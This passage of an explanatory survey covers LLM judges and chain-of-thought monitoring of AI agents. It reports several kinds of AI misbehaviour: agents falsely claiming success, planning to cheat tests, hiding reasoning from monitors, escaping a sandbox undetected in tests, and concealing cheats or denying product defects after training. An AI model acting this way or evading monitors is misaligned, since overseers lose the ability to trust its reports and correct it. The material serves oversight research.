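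*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test of weighted scores. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scoring out of 5, gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score as the other answer in 42.5%. When the ordinary scores' ties were broken at random, methods based on the judge's probabilities still usually did at least as well, with gains of up to five percentage points in average accuracy.

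### Judging with and without written reasons

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge is more consistent when it writes reasons before its verdict. They used SAGE, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are closer in quality. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 30 verdicts per question.

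The table shows how often the two orders gave conflicting verdicts for six of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Easy, with reasons | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with reasons | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
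| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without written reasons, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues suggest that weaker judges need the reasons while the strongest do not. But GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard set, and its consistency improved by more than eight points without reasons.

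When a judge writes new reasons for every pair, its criteria can shift, as in the sky example. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for all the comparisons. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and a measure of ranking contradictions fell by 11.0%. Most of the inconsistency remained, so shifting criteria can explain only part of it.

The ranking measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. If a correct ranking exists, the judge must have made at least that many mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the count averaged 4.1 out of 30 on the hard set, so at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because the measure misses consistent mistakes. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would have a count of zero, even if many of its verdicts were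 wrong.

People were not clearly better. Their verdicts conflicted in 33.2% of pairs on a sample of the hard set, but different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

### Preferring one's own output

Feng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models tended to rate their own output more favourably than other output. This is a bias only if their own output is no better, so a test for it needs an independent measure of quality.

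The effect on training depends on what the judge compares. GRPO compares attempts by a single model. If a judge added the same bonus b to all of them, the group mean would also rise by b, and the bonus would cancel:

(r + b) − (group mean + b) = r − group mean

The bonus would not cancel when a judge ranks different models or chooses between a person's work and its own. It could also distort training if the judge favoured some of the model's habits, such as a particular phrasing, because some attempts in a group may show those habits more than others.

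### Checking an agent's account

A judge evaluating an agent often reads the agent's account of its work along with its actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges can accept an agent's claim of success even when the visible evidence contradicts it. The judge's reasons and verdict may then agree because both depend on the same false claim. Finding the error requires comparing the account with the agent's actions and their results.

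Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table for four at 7 pm on Friday, and the agent reports that it has done so. A careful judge would list what the request requires, look for evidence that each requirement was met, and only then read the agent's account.

| Agent's claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The table is for four | The booking page shows four guests | Supported |
| The booking is for Friday at 7 pm | The booking page shows Thursday at 7 pm | Contradicted |
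| The restaurant has confirmed it | There is no confirmation page or email | Unsupported |

The wrong day is enough to fail the task. The missing confirmation is a separate problem, because pressing "Book" shows only that the agent tried to make a booking. A program could check both by looking up the reservation in the restaurant's system, without relying on a judge's reading of the screen.

*Gaming the Judge* found that telling judges to rely on the actions and screenshots reduced their errors but did not eliminate them. Judges that were harder to mislead also often recognised fewer real successes. Hiding the account until the judge has recorded a verdict should be safer than telling it to distrust the account, but this works only if the record is complete. If the restaurant confirmed the booking by telephone and the judge has no record of the call, a strict judge will reject a booking that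 succeeded.

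## Reading the chain for signs of misconduct

A developer that lets an agent work unattended can have a second model, called a monitor, read the agent's chain and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But the company's more recent study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), concludes that chains will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

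### What a monitor looks for

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It writes in its chain that the test only checks for the number 30, so a function that always returns 30 will pass. Both statements are true and the second follows from the first, so a judge grading the steps would find no error. A monitor should still flag the chain because the agent plans to cheat. The judge would mark an honest slip such as √169 = 16 wrong, but it would not be a sign of misconduct.

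*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer lists mistakes among the things overseers may need to detect, so looking for misconduct in a chain of reasoning overlaps with checking it for errors.

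A monitor does not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A chain that omits a hint, as in the experiments on faithful chains, may still reveal a plan to cheat. But an error-free chain does not help a monitor if it gives no clue to what the model will do.

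*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, scores monitoring by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The positive cases here are misconduct, not valid solutions, so the true positive rate is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags. A monitor with rates of 90% and 95% scores 0.86.

Those rates can still mean a lot of work for reviewers, because misconduct is usually rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs involved misconduct, this monitor would flag about nine of them, along with about 500 harmless runs.

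### An opportunity that could be lost

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that systems which "think" in human language give overseers a unique opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Like every other known method of oversight, chain monitoring lets some misconduct through, so they recommended using it alongside other methods.

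They also warned that the opportunity may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Anwar and colleagues explain the fragility by noting that training shapes the chain to help produce an answer that earns a high reward, while a monitor uses the same text to predict whether the model will misbehave. Ordinary training gives the model no reason to keep the information a monitor needs. For example, training a model to write shorter chains can remove steps that the model no longer needs but a monitor does.

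### Two proxies for monitorability

OpenAI's November study examined how four parts of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability:

- No-chain capability is how much a model can do without writing a chain. If a model can plan something harmful this way, the plan need not appear in any text.
- Controllability is how far a model can control what its chain says. A monitor can put less trust in a chain that the model can shape at will.

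The first two parts, pretraining and architecture, affected no-chain capability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and developers track its progress by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles further evidence that the two are strongly correlated and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. If lower perplexity causes the improvement, developers will find it hard to avoid, because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity.

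Some architectural changes had the same effect. A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next one. Longer calculations have to continue through the written text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times, so it can do more of the calculation before it writes each token.

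The other two parts, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, can increase controllability. This is awkward for developers because both are common ways to make models more capable.

OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect, and neither measures whether a monitor catches anything. A model may write a full chain even for a problem it could solve without one, and it may never control its chain unprompted even if it can do so when a user asks. The proxies could also miss a loss of monitorability, for instance if a model stopped mentioning something that influenced it.

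### A more reassuring result in March

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had been more optimistic about control. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* created more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the chain, such as writing only in lowercase or ending each sentence with a given word. It measured how often each of 13 reasoning models followed the instruction.

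No leading model followed the instruction more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The models generally understood the task. They often wrote in their chains that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the chain raised the scores only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control over the chain, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, more than tenfold in a small model that the researchers followed through training. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and promised to report the measure for future models.

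Those later reports made the result out of date. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report published with the model in September, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

The March and November results also seem to conflict, since reinforcement learning lowered control in the March study but could raise it in the November study. The March result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on maths, so it may not apply to larger models or a broader mix of tasks. That made it a weak basis for expecting control to keep falling as developers did more reinforcement learning.

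The March study also explains why its test is only a proxy. An ideal test would use models that already pursued harmful goals and check whether they could shape their chains to escape detection. Following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is a very different task.

### Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI tests leading models before their release. In December 2026 its researchers reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The figures that follow come from a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

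To measure no-chain capability, the researchers gave models maths problems and did not let them write out any working. They measured a problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had reached about six minutes.

The jump from six minutes to 40 is much larger than the previous trend would suggest. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models could complete without a chain had doubled roughly every year. At that rate, the jump would take more than two and a half years. But its size is uncertain. UK AISI warned that its earlier estimate for Astra's system card might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

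The Institute also told models to leave specified content out of their chains. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As in OpenAI's tests, the models were following an explicit instruction, and the Institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Another experiment tested monitors that see only a model's actions. The researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and systems a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which the Institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

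The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16% of the time. The monitor also caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The test therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2 would often escape from a well-protected system. It also does not show how well a monitor with access to the chain would have done. Still, the results make it harder to assume that monitors can rely on actions alone if chains become less informative.

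### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument over Astra began just before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI was using a technique that would leave less of a model's thinking in its text. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) argued that this might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He added that, by OpenAI's own account, better monitoring might have prevented a recent security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

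After the release, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. People on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 position paper. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned against a race towards models that no one can monitor.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company could rely on chain monitoring less and less. According to the system card, if future models showed similar declines in monitorability, OpenAI would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misconduct.

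The company disputed the cause and the immediate danger. It attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence. It said that it had not trained the chains directly to look good, and that its small use of recurrent depth had not weakened them much. It also found that monitors that saw both the chain and the actions still worked reliably. In its tests, Astra failed to hide reasoning that a task required it to write down. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) similarly described models that may be getting safer but also harder to monitor.

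Critics doubted that intelligence could explain the whole decline, because it was larger than earlier trends had suggested and coincided with a change in architecture. The November study confirms that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain, as the critics feared. But it also gives the intelligence explanation some support by linking that ability to lower perplexity, which every developer pursues. It remains unclear how much each factor contributed to the decline in Astra.

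The remedy depends on the cause of the decline. If the cause is a change in architecture, such as recurrent depth, a developer can reverse it, and rules could discourage competitors from making the same change. If the cause is capability itself, giving up recurrent depth would only delay the decline.

Outsiders can do little to settle the question because they can't compare versions of Astra with and without the change. Redwood Research, a safety research group, has proposed that companies test how their architectures affect monitorability and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check the companies' descriptions, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Constantin notes that a code of practice in Europe already calls for companies to send the EU's AI Office the reports on monitorability that the position paper requests.

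### Rewarding chains that carry information

If a developer tries to improve monitorability by penalising a model in training whenever the monitor flags its chain, the model may learn to keep misbehaving and write less revealing chains. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has committed to not training the chains of its leading models directly.

Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that involves no monitor. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the prompt, Z the chain and O the model's output, the quantity they want to increase is

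I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second is their uncertainty after also reading the chain.

Suppose the agent that has to repair a program can output only an honest fix or a cheat. Given the prompt alone, the two are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. The training algorithm samples two chains of reasoning, A and B.

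| What the chains say | Chance of an honest fix after A | After B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "I will deal with the test now" | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A plans a fix, B plans a cheat | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| The same, and the agent always follows its plan | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

To turn this into a reward for a single chain, the algorithm compares the probability of the output after that chain with its average probability after all n chains sampled for the same prompt:

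reward = (1 / output length) × log [p(output | its own chain) / average p(output | each chain)]

With the vague chains, an honest fix has a probability of 0.5 after its own chain and 0.5 on average, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If chain A states the plan and leads to a fix, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the reward is positive. The same rule rewards chain B for announcing a cheat and then cheating, because the reward does not depend on whether the behaviour is good.

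The probabilities come from the model being trained, so a chain could be informative to the model but meaningless to a person. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given chain, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. They also cap the rewards for the most informative chains so that training concentrates on the rest.

They tested the method on models previously trained to be harder to monitor. One was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. Another was gpt-oss-120b, acting as a customer-support agent, which had learned to deny product defects after training on documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. Those documents contained no examples of concealed reasoning. The values in the last column of the table are products of the average rates, so they are approximate.

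| Model | Misconduct | Share of misconduct flagged | Unflagged misconduct, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Programming, reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Programming, reward and limit | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, reward only | 0% | – | 0% |
| Customer support, reward and limit | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

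On programming, the reward alone seems to do best, but it also made the monitor flag 20.1% of honest programs, and only 20.7% of all programs really worked. With the limit, the monitor flagged 3.9% of honest programs and 48.6% of all programs worked, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. In customer support, the limit preserved some of the dishonesty that the reward alone had removed.

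Much of the improvement came from the model behaving better rather than disclosing more in its chains. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model behaves as before but now discloses it, from replacement, in which it writes a different chain and behaves differently. On programming tasks, the rise in working programs came mainly from replacement. The model began to write chains that it would have turned into correct code even before training. This is a good change, but the reward does not favour honest behaviour, so another model might change for the worse.

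A third test started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had already been trained to shorten its chains. A judge model rated how complete and readable the chains were, from 0 to 4. On GPQA, the shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48, and the new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 24% on AIME. These last two figures do not fit the claim in the paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability.

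The method also helped with a model that no one had made harder to monitor. Two monitors read partial chains from a small DeepSeek-R1 model and predicted whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. After the training, the monitors' balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three sets of requests.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares rewards based on a monitor with two methods that train a model on its own outputs, and reports that all three generally improved monitorability. The size of the gain varied with the model and the monitor, and the paper's two measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. Good results on these tests don't rule out the danger of concealment, which would grow as training puts more pressure on the chain.

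Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they studied failures they created on purpose, so the method may not work on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also have not tested whether the gains survive further training. On GPQA, the training did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its chain once they adjusted for length, which is reassuring about one of OpenAI's two proxies.

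The other proxy is a harder problem for this method. If a model's output were fixed before it wrote anything, that output would be equally likely after every chain. Each chain would then score zero, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.
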